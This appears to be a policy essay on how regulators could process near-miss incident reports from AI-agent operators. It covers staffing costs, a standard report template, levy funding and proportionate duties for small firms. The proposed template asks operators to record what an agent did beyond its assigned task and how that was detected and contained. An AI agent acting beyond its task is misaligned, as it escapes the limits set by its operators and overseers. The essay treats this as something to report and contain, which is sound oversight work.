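Suppose eight operators each report 500 near misses a month, and an official needs half an hour for each. That is 2,000 hours of work a month, enough to occupy about 13 full-time staff. Gardhouse and colleagues find that governments already struggle to pay for the technical expertise they need to oversee agents.

A good template would save some of the time. Eurasia Review proposes that each report describe the agent's original task and tools, what it did beyond the task, the evidence, how the organisation detected and contained it, any effect on others, and the conditions for resuming work. It also proposes that reports separate what the agent did from guesses about what it intended. With consistent fields, an authority could group similar cases automatically and give officials only the serious or unfamiliar ones. Monthly totals would be enough for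 minor errors.

More money would still be necessary. Stein and colleagues suggest that governments hire analysts or fund outside researchers, and start with a few data points that they can test and revise. They also cite evidence that incident reporting in healthcare works best when standard corrective actions follow. An authority that can act on 200 reports a year should therefore not collect 48,000. A levy on agent operators could pay for the analysts, as long as the authority chose and paid them, because monitoring that companies fund themselves can be poor.

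Large companies can spread the cost of compliance over millions of customers, which gives them an advantage over small operators. Eurasia Review acknowledges this objection and suggests common templates, shared evaluation facilities and narrow disclosure rules. It would be better to base the duties on what the agents do and how much of it they do than to exempt small companies entirely. An exemption would be simpler, but a ten-person operator can still handle billions of euros in payments. An operator whose agents only sort invoices might send no regular reports, while one whose agents make large payments would report monthly totals.
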